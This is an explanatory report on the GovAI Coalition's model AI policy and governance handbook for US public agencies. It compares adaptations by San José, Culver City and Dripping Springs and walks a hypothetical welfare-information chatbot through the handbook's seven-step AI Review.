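# The GovAI Coalition's model AI policy and governance handbook for public agencies

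## The coalition, its two documents and the NIST framework

The GovAI Coalition is a network of public agencies, mostly US state and local bodies, that writes free templates for governing artificial intelligence (AI) in government. The City of San José, California, founded it in November 2023. It is not connected to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is also called GovAI. The coalition's two core templates are a seven-page model AI policy, which an agency can adopt as its own rules, and a handbook that sets out who reviews an AI system, how the reviewer rates its risk, and what must happen before and after launch. The coalition wrote both to fit the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023.

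### Why agencies pooled the work

A public agency that buys an AI product depends on the vendor to explain it. According to *Government AI Coalition*, the GovAI Coalition's own page on San José's website, the city's AI and digital privacy team asked companies in 2023 about privacy and data use in their products, and the companies hesitated to answer. Colleagues in other governments told the team they had the same problem.

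One city has little leverage over a vendor that doesn't want to answer its questions, but a questionnaire shared by hundreds of buyers is harder to refuse. The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024), which accompanied the first templates, adds that common expectations suit vendors too, since they can then develop one solution for hundreds of local agencies.

The other difficulty is staffing. Writing rules for AI requires legal, security and purchasing knowledge and some grasp of the technology, and a small town may have nobody to spare for it. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) describes public-sector workers as short of resources and personnel, and gives this as the reason the coalition designed its risk-rating method to be easy to apply. In its 2024 guide, the coalition promised "fill-in-the-blank" templates that even the smallest towns could use.

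About 50 agencies joined the first meeting, a video call in the first week of November 2023. The coalition publicly released its first templates on 13 March 2024. Five San José employees coordinated the work, and volunteers from other governments, including the cities of San Antonio and Long Beach, Colorado's revenue department and the Oregon transit district TriMet, wrote the drafts outside their normal jobs. By the release, the coalition had more than 150 agencies and 400 public servants. The GovAI Coalition (2025) reported over 850 agencies and 2,500 members in slides from August 2025. By April 2026 it had passed 900 agencies and 3,000 members, according to Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*. A few of the newer members are in Canada, the United Kingdom and Spain.

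These numbers measure interest in the templates better than use of them. An agency joins by filling in an application form and can remain a member for years without adopting any part of either document. In 2024 the coalition already listed over 150 agencies, but its goal was for 100 to have adopted policies or practices based on the templates by March 2025.

### From city project to nonprofit

On 7 April 2026 San José's city council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit. Khaled Tawfik, the city's chief information officer and chair of the coalition's board, told the council that the coalition's status as a city initiative limited its ability to grow and raise money. The Packard Foundation, a private charity, gave a $150,000 grant to pay for the transition. Other philanthropic organisations had shown interest in giving but were reluctant while the coalition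 remained government-backed, according to a memo to the council that San José Spotlight reported on before the vote.

The second reason was that volunteers with full-time government jobs had produced most of the material. Jonathan Behnke, San Diego's chief information officer and a board member, told San José Spotlight that a nonprofit could employ dedicated staff instead. This would especially help with the templates, because documents about AI go out of date quickly and have to be revised.

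Government officials will still make up the board, with no seat reserved for San José or any other city. Macasero reports in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* that they will serve as individuals and will not formally represent their employers. The plan also includes income from paid events, training and private-sector sponsorship. Sponsorship is a little awkward given the coalition's origins, since some of the likeliest sponsors presumably sell AI to governments and would receive its questionnaires.

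Tawfik expected the coalition to need about nine months, until January 2027, to obtain 501(c)(3) status, the federal tax exemption for charities. In the meantime it has become a project of the Hopewell Fund, an established nonprofit that acts as its fiscal sponsor, receiving and administering its money until it has its own exemption. The coalition has also advertised for its first executive director, and Tawfik was still chairing the board when Industry Insider — California's *GovAI Coalition Looks to Fill New Top Leadership Spot* covered the search. The advertisement, the GovAI Coalition's *Executive Director*, set 16 September 2026 for the first review of applications and offers a salary of $185,000 to $230,000. Even the bottom of that range exceeds the whole Packard grant, so the new director will have to raise money early. Tawfik has promised further news at the coalition's annual summit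 on 9 to 11 December 2026.

Responsibility for the templates is changing. More than 600 volunteers, in five committees and a number of working groups, do the coalition's work. The future director, with a small paid team, is to oversee its publications and guide the testing and improvement of its resources. San José's website still hosts the templates, and the job advertisement links there for the coalition's home page. These changes don't affect agencies that have already adopted the templates, because each agency maintains its own copy. The handbook's cover page has a space for the name of the agency's AI office as the body that maintains and updates it, and the coalition's later revisions apply only if someone at the agency adds them.

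### How the policy and the handbook divide the work

The GovAI Coalition's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) is the binding document, written in terms of "will", "shall" and "must". It sets principles, assigns responsibilities and lists prohibited uses. Employees who violate it may face discipline up to dismissal, and contractors may face a claim for breach of contract. It covers procedure briefly, in a single numbered item that requires the agency to conduct an AI Review (the coalition's term for its check of an AI system from proposal to monitoring) and refers the reader elsewhere for the details.

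The details are in the handbook, whose stated purpose is to guide staff in complying with the policy. A purchasing officer would look there to find out whether a product counts as AI or which form to send the vendor. The AI Review takes up about fifteen of its pages. The coalition called the 2024 version the AI Policy Manual and renamed it a handbook in the 2025 revision, though the 2025 policy still refers in places to an "AI Governance Manual".

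The policy makes the handbook's practical instructions binding. It requires everyone who operates AI for the agency to follow the handbook and treats failure to do so as a violation of the policy, so once an agency has adopted both, the policy's penalties apply to the instructions as well. The arrangement is convenient because senior officials or elected members approve a short policy that should seldom need changing, while the AI office keeps the longer handbook up to date. It also means that the office can probably change the rules staff must follow, and can be disciplined for breaking, without a new vote.

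Each agency decides who adopts the policy. In its 2024 guide, the coalition advised members to take the text to their highest governing body, such as a city council or county board of supervisors. The 2025 policy ends with signature lines for the chief information officer, or an equivalent, and for the head of human resources or employee relations, who approves it for posting. An agency could therefore treat it as an internal administrative rule. A council vote takes longer but gives the rules more public weight.

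Both documents use square brackets throughout to mark what the adopting agency has to supply. Many hold a name or a job title, such as "[Agency]" or "[Chief AI Officer (CAIO), or equivalent]". The words "or equivalent" let an agency without a chief AI officer write in an officer it already employs. Other brackets hold a number, such as the days allowed for reporting an emergency use of AI, or an outside document, such as the agency's existing privacy policy. Some in the handbook are blank, with an instruction to describe the agency's own use of AI. A few enclose matters of substance, including most of the list of prohibited uses, and there the agency has to decide what its rules will be. The City of San José's *San Jose AI Policy 1.7.12* fills in the template's bracketed reference to a manual or handbook with "the City's AI Handbook" and puts the chief information officer in charge of it.

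Neither document has any force until an agency adopts it. The coalition is an association with no regulatory power over its members. On its page, it warns that the templates are for reference and are not legal advice, and it advises agencies to consult their own lawyers. State law on public records, procurement or employment applies whatever the templates contain.

Three companion templates supply parts that the policy calls for. In the AI FactSheet, a vendor describes its system. The vendor agreement is a contract addendum that makes the coalition's expectations legally binding on the vendor. The incident response plan covers problems such as a system leaking confidential information or repeatedly producing wrong answers.

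### Five roles for a small agency

The model policy gives duties to seven officers or offices besides the ordinary departments, from the chief information security officer to the attorney's office. Few small towns have all seven. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Starter Guide*, a two-page introduction in seven steps, cuts the list to five people:

- a cybersecurity specialist
- a lawyer, or whoever deals with legal questions
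- a purchasing officer
- the head of technology
- a volunteer to act as the agency's "AI expert"

The coalition's August 2025 slides make the five roles even easier to fill. Existing staff should take all of them, and one person may hold several.

The AI expert need not know much about AI at the start, because the coalition expects them to learn through its meetings and materials. It suggests someone who already works close to data or privacy, such as a data manager, privacy officer or technology policy lead, but anyone willing to learn will do. The agency's leaders then settle on a policy and decide which uses of AI to prohibit, after checking that no department already has such a use running. Purchasing and legal staff then receive the AI FactSheet and the vendor agreement, the cybersecurity person gets the incident response plan, and the AI expert gets the handbook. The agency next looks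 for useful applications and trains its staff, and the coalition asks it to upload the finished policy so that other members can borrow from it.

This is a realistic way to start with the staff a small agency has, but it gives one person a lot of responsibility. The handbook assigns the AI Review to the chief AI officer, and in an agency with five roles or fewer that job will normally fall to the AI expert. The coalition concedes in the handbook that rating a system's risk depends on context and requires subject-matter expertise. A privacy officer may well have enough expertise, but a volunteer chosen mainly for being willing will have to rely on the forms, colleagues in other agencies, and the vendor's own account of its product.

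### The NIST framework

The coalition presents its templates as a translation of national guidance into something a local office can fill in, and the NIST framework is the main text it translates. NIST cannot compel anyone to use the framework. An organisation may apply all of it or pick the parts that suit its means. The framework has four functions, which a city buying a tool to translate its public meetings might carry out like this:

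| Function | What it covers | What the city might do |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Rules, responsibilities and culture across the organisation | Keep an inventory of its AI systems and name the official who answers for each |
| Map | The purpose and setting of a particular system, and whom it could affect | Write down which residents will rely on the translation and what a mistranslation could cost them |
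| Measure | Testing and tracking of the risks found | Check accuracy in each language, with recordings from real meetings |
| Manage | Decisions about those risks | Decide whether to go ahead, and settle who may switch the tool off |

Govern applies across the other three functions. Most users would move from Govern to Map and then to Measure or Manage, though NIST (2023) stresses that the actions are not a checklist and need not be taken in a fixed order. The functions contain 72 subcategories (19 under Govern, 18 under Map, 22 under Measure and 13 under Manage), each describing a result that an organisation should reach. One Govern subcategory, for example, is that the organisation has a safe procedure for retiring AI systems. The subcategories do not specify who should do the work, which form to use or when to finish, and the coalition wrote its handbook largely to fill that gap. The coalition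 notes in the handbook that the framework does not describe exactly how to evaluate AI risk.

NIST also lists the traits of a trustworthy AI system. Such a system does its intended job reliably, does not endanger people, property or the environment, and can withstand attacks and recover from failures. Someone is accountable for its results, and information about it is available to the people who deal with it. Users can understand how it reaches an output and what the output means. It also protects privacy and treats people fairly, which includes limiting harmful bias. These traits can conflict. For instance, protecting privacy may reduce accuracy when data are sparse. NIST leaves the organisation to resolve such conflicts based on its own context and values, openly and with reasons it can defend.

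NIST states in a notice on the framework's online edition that it is revising version 1.0, and that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The model policy includes equity among its guiding principles, and one group of Govern subcategories in version 1.0 covers diversity, equity and inclusion in decisions about risk. For an agency that wants to keep its policy in line with NIST, equity may be the first point on which the two texts differ.

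## The model AI policy and what agencies change in it

### Whom and what the policy covers

The GovAI Coalition's 2025 model policy covers every AI system that an agency deploys or that someone else deploys on its behalf. The 2024 template covered only systems the agency itself deployed, so a vendor running a tool for a city on the vendor's own servers could have argued that the policy didn't cover the tool.

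The policy also applies to full-time and part-time staff, interns, consultants, contractors, partners and volunteers if they buy, configure, develop, operate or maintain the agency's AI, or if they use AI to provide services to the agency. The last condition is broad enough to cover a consultant who drafts a traffic study with a chatbot the city never bought, and probably a library volunteer who uses one to write a flyer.

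The GovAI Coalition takes its definition of AI from a federal statute. In short, AI is a machine-based system that builds a model from its inputs and draws inferences from it to make predictions, recommendations or decisions that serve objectives set by people. The policy also gives two different definitions of "AI system". The opening section defines it as any software, hardware or tool that "operates in whole or in part using AI". The glossary at the end defines it as any system, software, sensor or process that automatically generates outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that "augment or replace human decision-making". A system can therefore meet the glossary definition without using AI.

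Suppose a city's parking-permit program refuses every application from outside a zone, using a fixed rule that a programmer wrote. The program replaces a clerk's decision, so it is an AI system under the glossary. But it builds no model from data, so it probably isn't AI under the federal definition, and the opening section would leave it out. The opening section would cover video-call software that uses AI to blur the background, but the glossary would not, because the software makes no decision for anyone. The policy doesn't state which definition prevails, so it is unclear whether the agency must conduct an AI Review of either product. An agency can avoid the problem by deleting one definition before it adopts the text.

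The 2024 template credited the opening definition to Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the 2025 template keeps the wording without the credit. The revocation doesn't affect agencies that adopted the earlier version, because the definition is part of their own policies.

### Eight principles and five duties

The policy lists eight guiding principles, which the coalition left unchanged between 2024 and 2025:

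- **Human-centered design:** the agency evaluates AI services for their impact on the public.
- **Security and safety:** safeguards prevent unauthorised access, and the agency minimises risks to individuals, society and the environment.
- **Privacy:** the agency protects personal and sensitive data from unauthorised access, disclosure and manipulation.
- **Transparency:** the agency tells the public what its AI systems are for without waiting to be asked, and documents their data sources and how they work.
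- **Equity:** AI systems support equitable outcomes for everyone, and the agency manages bias to reduce harm.
- **Accountability:** particular people answer for each system, and human oversight keeps it within the law.
- **Effectiveness:** systems are reliable and do what the agency deployed them to do.
- **Workforce empowerment:** education, training and collaboration enable staff to use AI in their jobs.

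The principles describe goals but set no thresholds. For example, the policy has no measure for whether an outcome is equitable or a system is reliable enough. This would make it hard to discipline anyone for falling short of the principles.

The policy gives the agency five duties whenever it buys, builds or runs an AI system. The agency must uphold the principles and conduct an AI Review, which the chief AI officer coordinates. It must obtain technical documentation, either by having the vendor complete the AI FactSheet or by writing an equivalent for a system it builds itself. It must also hold contractors to the coalition's contract requirements for AI and follow its incident response plan when something goes wrong.

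To help enforce these duties, the policy also requires departments to check their own compliance at least once a year. The executive office, such as a city manager's office, may inspect any use of AI and order a department to change or stop it.

The 2025 template also describes the jobs of chief AI officer and chief privacy officer separately, and sends reports of harm to the chief AI officer. In the 2024 version, the chief AI officer's job description was mostly about digital privacy, and reports of harm went to a chief privacy officer who was missing from the list of roles.

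### Six prohibited uses

The template prohibits these uses of AI:

1. real-time and covert biometric identification, such as live facial recognition without people's knowledge
2. classifying people's emotions from their facial or body movements
3. fully automated decisions that substantially affect individuals, without meaningful human oversight
4. social scoring, or tracking and classifying people by behaviour, socioeconomic status or personal characteristics
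5. manipulating people's thinking or behaviour
6. autonomous weapons

In a drafting comment on the 2024 template, the GovAI Coalition told agencies to replace these bracketed examples with their own list and to define each use. It supplied sample definitions for every example except automated decisions. The 2025 text omits the advice and the samples, which is a loss because several prohibitions are hard to apply without a definition.

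Read literally, the prohibition on social scoring covers a program that sorts applicants for a rent subsidy by income, because the program classifies people by socioeconomic status. The 2024 sample definition is much narrower. It describes a score that ranks people against one another and affects their access to services, using personal data not directly linked to the score's purpose. Income is directly linked to a rent subsidy, so the program would be allowed under this definition.

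The sample definition of emotion analysis, by contrast, widens the prohibition. The prohibition mentions only faces and bodies, but the definition adds language, so the prohibition would also cover software that sorts residents' emails into angry and satisfied ones. An agency that wants to use such software should be aware of this difference before copying both provisions.

The biometrics prohibition also has gaps. It covers only identification that is both real-time and covert, so it doesn't apply to a police department that searches recorded footage afterwards, and arguably not to one that runs live facial recognition under a prominent sign. How far the policy restricts automated decisions depends on what counts as "meaningful" oversight, which neither template defines. A clerk who approves every recommendation without reading the file is involved in the decision, but few people would call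 that meaningful oversight.

### Retiring a system, and public records

Under the policy's "sunset" rule, an agency must stop using an AI system if the chief AI officer determines that it no longer has "positive utility" for residents. Only the city manager or council, or their equivalents, can grant an exception. If a sudden stop would significantly disrupt services, the agency phases the system out. The rule usefully gives the judgement and the power to overrule it to different people. But it sets no test for positive utility and no date for assessing it, so a mediocre system could run for years without anyone deciding whether to keep it.

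The two-sentence public records clause names the agency's records law and directs staff to follow existing procedures for retention and disclosure. It doesn't specify whether a chatbot prompt is a record the agency must keep, which is the question staff are most likely to have.

### Rules for staff

Most employees will never conduct an AI Review, but a few rules still apply to them. Anyone who learns that an AI system has caused harm must report it to their supervisor and to the chief AI officer. The template sets no deadline for reporting and doesn't define harm.

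The 2025 version adds two optional sections. One covers exceptions. Staff must follow every control in the policy unless the chief AI officer has granted a specific exception in writing, and the agency treats a violation without one as a security incident. In an emergency, the department director can approve an AI tool, but must do so in writing before anyone uses it. The department then has 30 days, or another period the agency chooses, to submit the use to the chief AI officer for review. The section doesn't bar the chief AI officer from granting exceptions for prohibited uses, so an agency that wants those prohibitions to be absolute would have to add a sentence saying so.

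The other optional section covers blocked websites. When an agency restricts access to an AI tool, it redirects the employee, where feasible, to an internal page of approved alternatives. The coalition reasons that an employee who finds a tool blocked may otherwise move agency data to a personal device and use the tool there. The chief information security officer assigns a department to reassess AI platforms regularly.

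The handbook leaves each agency to decide whether to write its own guidelines for employees on generative AI, meaning tools such as chatbots that produce text or images on request. San José issued such guidelines in 2023, before the coalition existed, and other cities borrowed from them, including Brisbane, a small city in California. In its own rules that year, Brisbane credited San José, along with Boston, Seattle, three other local governments and ChatGPT.

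*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Workplan* (Fernandez and Brown, 2025), a report to Brisbane's council, attaches those rules. Staff must never enter personal or confidential information into a generative AI tool, and should treat every prompt as if anyone could read it online. They must check the facts in its output and say when AI contributed substantially to a piece of work. The model policy leaves open whether prompts and outputs are subject to public records requests, but under these rules staff should assume that they are.

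The experience of Brisbane, which hasn't adopted the coalition's template, suggests why such guidelines are worth having early. Nearly 60% of the 46 staff who responded to a survey were already using AI tools at work. After six employees had tried Microsoft's Copilot for three months, Fernandez and Brown proposed it as a safe, approved option, with a free online course as a condition of access. Licences for all full-time staff would cost about $34,440 a year.

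### San José's own version

San José's policy, numbered 1.7.12, took effect on 28 June 2024, about three months after the coalition released its first templates. In Industry Insider's *AI Group, New Guidelines to Chart a Path Forward for San Jose*, Khaled Tawfik said the city developed it with other member cities and aligned it with the template. Tawfik and the city manager, Jennifer Maguire, signed it as part of the city's administrative manual. The coalition's founding member therefore seems to have adopted its policy internally rather than by the council vote that the coalition recommended to others.

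The City of San José kept all eight principles but put effectiveness first and added a line on protecting the city's information from fake AI-generated content. It resolved the problem with the definitions by dropping the one in the opening section and rewriting the glossary entry to cover only systems that use AI, so the parking-permit program would be outside its policy.

San José kept five of the template's six prohibited uses and left out autonomous weapons, though its list is explicitly open-ended. It also narrowed the rule on automated decisions. The template's rule covers decisions that "substantially impact" people, while San José's covers only those that substantially affect their rights or safety. Software that rejects small business grant applications might be prohibited under the template but allowed in San José.

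San José's policy also asks less of vendors. Under the template, the purchasing office requires every AI vendor to complete the FactSheet and every contractor to accept the contract requirements. San José's finance department asks all bidders to disclose any use of AI, but they must provide the documentation and accept the contract requirements only if the city's digital privacy officer asks them to. This saves work on trivial products but relies on the privacy officer to identify the products that need more scrutiny. The same officer coordinates AI Reviews, since the policy has no chief AI officer. San José also cut the annual compliance check and the executive office's power to inspect.

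In April 2026, the week the council voted to make the coalition a nonprofit, StateScoop's *San Jose, California, city leaders vote to make AI coalition an independent* reported that city officials had also approved an updated framework for managing AI and data across departments. Tawfik said the aim was to formalise how the city evaluates and deploys AI tools. The update doesn't seem to have changed policy 1.7.12. The City of San José's *2026 AEA Negotiations City Comprehensive Package Proposal C* (2026), an offer to a union dated 28 May, includes a draft revision of the policy that records no change since June 2024. Apart from the dates, the draft differs from the 2024 text only in two additions that the city offered in the negotiations. The April changes were therefore elsewhere, perhaps in the city's AI handbook or internal procedures.

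### Culver City and Dripping Springs

Two smaller cities credit the coalition in their AI policies but have used its template very differently. In California, the City of Culver City's *Artificial Intelligence (“AI”) Governance Policy* (2026), in force since 13 March 2026, follows the template almost line by line. Its acknowledgement repeats the 2024 template's reference to "over 150 state and local agencies", so the city evidently worked from the older text. In Texas, the City of Dripping Springs's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025), last modified on 2 December 2025, follows the coalition's model by its own account but rewrites most of it in plainer English and adds state law.

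| | 2025 template | San José | Culver City | Dripping Springs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "AI system" | Two definitions | One, which requires the use of AI | Both definitions, nearly unchanged | The definition in Texas law |
| Who receives reports of harm | Supervisor and chief AI officer | Supervisor, digital privacy officer and employee relations office, within 24 hours | Supervisor and city manager's office, immediately | Supervisor and IT director, right away and in writing |
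| Who can grant a general exception | Chief AI officer | No such clause | City manager | IT director or city administrator |
| Who can keep a system that has lost its usefulness | City manager or council | Chief information officer | An "appointing authority" | No sunset rule |

Culver City copied the six prohibited uses and the 2024 sample definitions, including the label "Example definition", so its policy has the same mismatch over emotion analysis. It added prohibitions on any AI use that discriminates, with a long list of protected characteristics, and on deepfakes. The deepfake definition includes any computer-generated image of a person doing something they never did. On a strict reading, that could prevent the city from making an AI illustration of a mayor opening a park before the event has happened.

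Its sunset rule adds a check by requiring the city attorney's office to agree that a system has lost its usefulness. But the exception is looser than the template's. The policy counts department heads as appointing authorities, so the head of the department that uses a system could apparently decide to keep it.

Culver City's most original change is to protect employees from discipline for an AI system's inaccuracies if they used it in good faith and followed the city's policies and training. The template has no such protection. Culver City's policy also exempts off-duty use, personal devices and union activity, unless city data or systems are involved. This exemption is hard to reconcile with another line, which extends the policy to all work for the city, whether or not the employee used city equipment.

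Dripping Springs cut more of the template. Its policy keeps seven of the eight principles, omitting equity, and has no counterpart to the prohibitions on emotion analysis or autonomous weapons. It defines cognitive behavioural manipulation, in words from the 2024 samples, but doesn't include it in the list of prohibited uses. Unlike the template, the policy lists tools by name. Staff may use ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok, Gemini and Claude, and may not use DeepSeek. Any other tool needs the IT director's approval, which staff request on a form several pages long.

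The city also added requirements that residents see a notice before or during their first interaction with one of its AI tools and that its website include a link for complaints about AI. Employees who use a computer for at least a quarter of their work must take AI training every year. The form states that prompts, outputs and logs are subject to the Texas public records law. The template allows a new tool to be reviewed later in an emergency, but the city removed that option, so the IT director must always approve a new tool before anyone uses it.

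Employees can follow a list of named tools more easily than a principle, though the list will need constant updating. Simplicity is a weaker reason for dropping equity and several prohibitions, since each takes only a line. An agency can follow and credit the coalition's model while leaving out protections that residents would expect in its policy.

### Job replacement and San José's unions

The workforce empowerment principle commits agencies to training staff and giving them a part in the use of AI, but it doesn't guarantee their jobs. Culver City went slightly further. It renamed the principle "Workforce Enablement" and required its AI Reviews to assess the expected impact on employees. Its online introduction to the policy commits the city to augmenting its workforce, not replacing it.

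In March 2026 AFSCME Local 101, San José's largest public-sector union, proposed a binding rule that the city may not use AI to replace workers. According to StateScoop, the proposal said that "Technology shall not be implemented in a manner that eliminates bargaining unit work", meaning work that union members do. The union also wanted limits on AI in hiring and performance monitoring, as San José Spotlight reported, and a joint committee of union and city representatives to review new systems before deployment. That committee would have given workers a role in approving AI, which neither the template nor San José's policy provides.

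A second union, IFPTE Local 21, which represents engineers, architects, maintenance supervisors and managers, submitted its own proposal on 19 March. The city replied in writing on 9 April with *City Counterproposal to IFPTE Proposal #16* (City of San José, 2026). It offered to amend its AI policy so that AI could not be the sole determining factor in hiring, promotion, discipline or evaluation, and to hold an annual meeting on technology. The counterproposal did not mention job replacement.

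The 7 May version of IFPTE Local 21's *Proposal #16* (2026) used the same "sole determining factor" wording, so the two sides were close on employment decisions. This wording is a modest safeguard, since software could still rank every applicant as long as a person made the final choice. The union also wanted to limit the transfer of its members' work to contractors or automated systems, and to have the city negotiate over retraining and reassignment whenever technology changed people's jobs.

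The City of San José made a partial concession in its offer of 28 May. If AI would lead to workforce reductions, the city would "consider" training, reskilling and reassignment before layoffs. This is much weaker than a ban, because the city could consider these alternatives and still go ahead with the layoffs. Officials would also meet the union regularly to discuss which job classifications were vulnerable to AI. The offer also said that employees remain "ultimately responsible" for the accuracy of their work when they use AI. Culver City's good-faith clause protects its employees on this point.

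Mediation failed in July. When the unions prepared to vote on a strike in August, the two sides still disagreed about AI and pay, according to *San José Strike Vote This Week Could Set Up a Major Work* (2026), a report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED. In October they reached a tentative three-year agreement that includes annual raises of 3% and safeguards on the use of AI. KQED reported on 12 October, in *San José Averts Strike With Tentative Labor Deal*, that the agreement covered up to 4,500 workers in AFSCME Local 101 and the managers' unit of IFPTE Local 21, and that the council was expected to approve it by the end of the month. If those safeguards match the May offer, San José must consider retraining before it lays anyone off, but may still replace workers with AI. Under the May offer, the amendments to policy 1.7.12 would also take effect only if every recognised bargaining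 unit agreed, so a deal with these two groups alone would not have brought them into force.

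## The handbook's review process, applied to a benefits chatbot

The AI Review has seven steps, which can be illustrated with an example from the handbook. An agency wants a chatbot that uses ChatGPT to tell residents how to apply for welfare programs. The GovAI Coalition asks whether this system is medium-risk or high-risk, and says only that the answer depends heavily on context.

The handbook gives no further details, so these are hypothetical. A county's human services department wants to put the chatbot on its website to answer questions about food and cash assistance in English and Spanish. The chatbot can't see case files and doesn't decide who qualifies. Staff will read a sample of conversations every week, and residents can still phone or visit the office. The contract would cost $80,000 a year, above the county's limit for buying without competing bids.

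### Who acts at each step

| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposal | Department and its AI lead; purchasing office | Describe the chatbot and refer the request to the chief AI officer |
| 2. Risk analysis | Chief AI officer | Rates the risk as low, medium or high |
| 3. Assessment | Department; vendor | Complete the impact assessment form and the AI FactSheet |
| 4. Public engagement | Chief AI officer | Collects residents' views |
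| 5. Review | Chief AI officer and other IT divisions; sometimes the attorney's office and the council | Approve, reject or ask for changes |
| 6. Pre-launch preparation | Chief AI officer; often the vendor | Publish the documents and train staff |
| 7. Monitoring | Department; vendor | Report on use and on changes to the system |

The chief AI officer takes part in almost every step, writing the agency's AI rules, rating the chatbot, meeting residents and then helping decide whether to approve it. The attorney's office joins case by case. The council may have to approve a riskier system, and the chief information officer can send a review to one of the council's committees. An advisory group of outside experts, civil rights representatives and members of the public can comment, but the agency still decides.

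A security review by the chief information security officer provides some check. But a drafting note in the 2024 *AI Policy Manual* allows that officer to also serve as chief AI officer, so in a small agency one person could conduct both reviews.

### The proposal

The department's AI lead, its contact for the chief AI officer, explains what the chatbot is for, what data it collects and what the county would gain. Purchasing staff flag a product as possible AI if it uses data to provide predictions, recommendations, insights or decisions, if it augments or replaces human decision-making, or if the company markets it with words such as "personalized", "tailored" or "adaptive". A mail-merge program might be flagged for its advertising alone, but a false alarm does little harm because the chief AI officer can dismiss it at the next step.

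The handbook lists systems that always need an AI Review, including predictive policing, licence plate readers, software that automates a decision people traditionally review, and translation for a city's 311 helpline. The list also includes any AI system expensive enough to need a request for proposals. The county's chatbot is that expensive, so the county must review it whatever its risk rating.

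For purchases that aren't obviously about AI, the 2025 handbook also sensibly advises agencies to require bidders to disclose any AI they propose to use. If the county had asked only for a new website, a vendor offering one with a built-in chatbot would have to disclose the chatbot.

### Rating the risk

The rating depends mainly on whether the people affected can opt out and how severe the harm could be. Severity depends on the type of output, the level of human oversight, the area of life affected, how long the effect lasts and whether anyone can reverse it.

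The 2024 manual explained how to rank three of these. It rated decisions as riskier than forecasts, systems with no oversight as riskier than those that need a person to act each time, and effects on civil rights as more serious than effects on recreation. The 2025 text drops this explanation, which would have helped first-time reviewers.

The GovAI Coalition then describes three tiers:

- Low risk: people opt in, the system informs but doesn't decide, and its effects are reversible and usually short. Examples are matching people to appointment slots, autocorrect, and general research with generative AI that doesn't feed into public documents or decisions.
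- Medium risk: the system uses identifiable information to provide a targeted service, with periodic oversight. Examples are software that recommends job openings, tutoring software that adapts to a student, and a model that evaluates loan applications for a loan officer to decide.
- High risk: the system may affect rights or safety, often with no way to opt out and little human oversight. Examples are real-time facial recognition, sentencing recommendations, and unsupervised estimates of a person's risk for insurance, credit, employment or healthcare.

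The county's chatbot has traits from all three tiers. A reasonable reviewer might rate it like this:

| Factor | The county's chatbot | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Inability to opt out | Residents can phone or visit instead | Low |
| Type of output | Information, though people will act on it | Low to medium |
| Oversight | Nobody checks an answer before the resident reads it; staff sample conversations weekly | Medium to high |
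| Area of impact | Access to food and cash assistance | High |
| Duration | A wrong answer could cost a family a month's aid or more | Medium |
| Reversibility | Staff can correct errors they find, but someone who never applies has no decision to appeal | Medium to high |

The written instructions have no weights or formula for combining these ratings, so one reviewer could choose medium because the chatbot decides nothing, while another could choose high because a family wrongly told it doesn't qualify may go without food. The coalition's rule for unclear cases is to take the higher tier and conduct a full review, so the chatbot is high-risk.

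The rule changes little in this case, because medium-risk systems also need a full review. The high rating mainly strengthens the case for public outreach and a council vote. The rule matters more on the border between low and medium risk, since low-risk systems can skip the full review. The rating also depends on the county keeping its phone line. If the county cut the phone staff a year after launch, many residents would lose their alternative to the chatbot, and the chief AI officer would have to rate it again.

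### Problems with the tiers

The tiers are meant to sort systems by whether people can opt out and how much harm the system could cause, but several of the listed traits concern documentation. For a low-risk system, the agency knows the accuracy figures and has documents on how the system stores data. For a medium-risk system, it knows most of the accuracy figures but not how the system stores data. For a high-risk system, it has no documentation of how the system handles data.

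The risk rating mixes the stakes of using a system with how well its vendor documents it. How much a vendor discloses doesn't change the stakes, whether the system is a chatbot for park opening hours or a sentencing tool. The rating also comes too early to account for documentation, because the chief AI officer rates the system at step 2 and the vendor supplies most of this information in the AI FactSheet at step 3. It would be better to rate only the stakes at step 2 and treat missing documents as a reason to withhold approval later.

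Some high-risk examples shouldn't reach a review. Autonomous weapons are on the high-risk list, but the model policy prohibits them, along with covert real-time facial recognition. The seven steps don't include a check for prohibited uses, so someone who read only the handbook might conclude that an agency could approve an autonomous weapon after a careful enough review.

The low tier's description refers to anonymised information, but one of its examples is software that "generates a comprehensive profile of a client by aggregating inputted data". A welfare client's profile could include income, illnesses and children's names. The coalition may have meant a screen that gathers a caseworker's notes in one place, but if the department later bought software to combine chatbot conversations with case files, it could cite this example to avoid a full review.

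The high tier's terms "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" come from federal guidance issued under President Biden. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes how the guidance required extra assessments for such AI and notes that the Trump administration has since revoked it. The White House budget office's replacement, memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, uses a single category, "high-impact AI", for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The county's chatbot might fall outside that category because it only gives information. Neither policy binds a county, so the county can still use the handbook's terms, but staff who look them up will find a policy that is no longer in force.

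### The impact assessment form

At step 3 the department completes the impact assessment form. Its questions fall under eight headings: the project's objective, the vendor, privacy, transparency, equity, human oversight, accessibility and liability. The practical questions are the most useful for the chatbot. Why automate these answers, and what else did the department consider? How would a resident know that an answer was wrong and get it corrected? Who can stop the chatbot, and how would the service continue without it?

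The 2025 version added the privacy heading, along with questions about misuse and residents' objections. It also broadened a question about children to cover other protected groups, such as older people and people with disabilities.

The form has no scores or pass mark, and the department that wants the chatbot writes the answers. A busy manager could answer the question about inaccuracy with one line promising that staff will correct any errors. The chief AI officer should press for a more specific answer. For the question of how the agency can test the system before using it, the county could have caseworkers write 200 questions with known answers, put them to the chatbot in both languages, and attach the results to the form.

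### Scoring the bids

Because the county needs a request for proposals, it doesn't have a vendor yet, and every bidder must submit an AI FactSheet. A subject expert then puts further questions to the bidders in ten categories:

1. system overview
2. training data and model
3. system operations
4. performance evaluation
5. ethical considerations
6. system reliability
7. interpretability and explanation
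8. monitoring and correction
9. studies and transparency
10. user interaction and feedback

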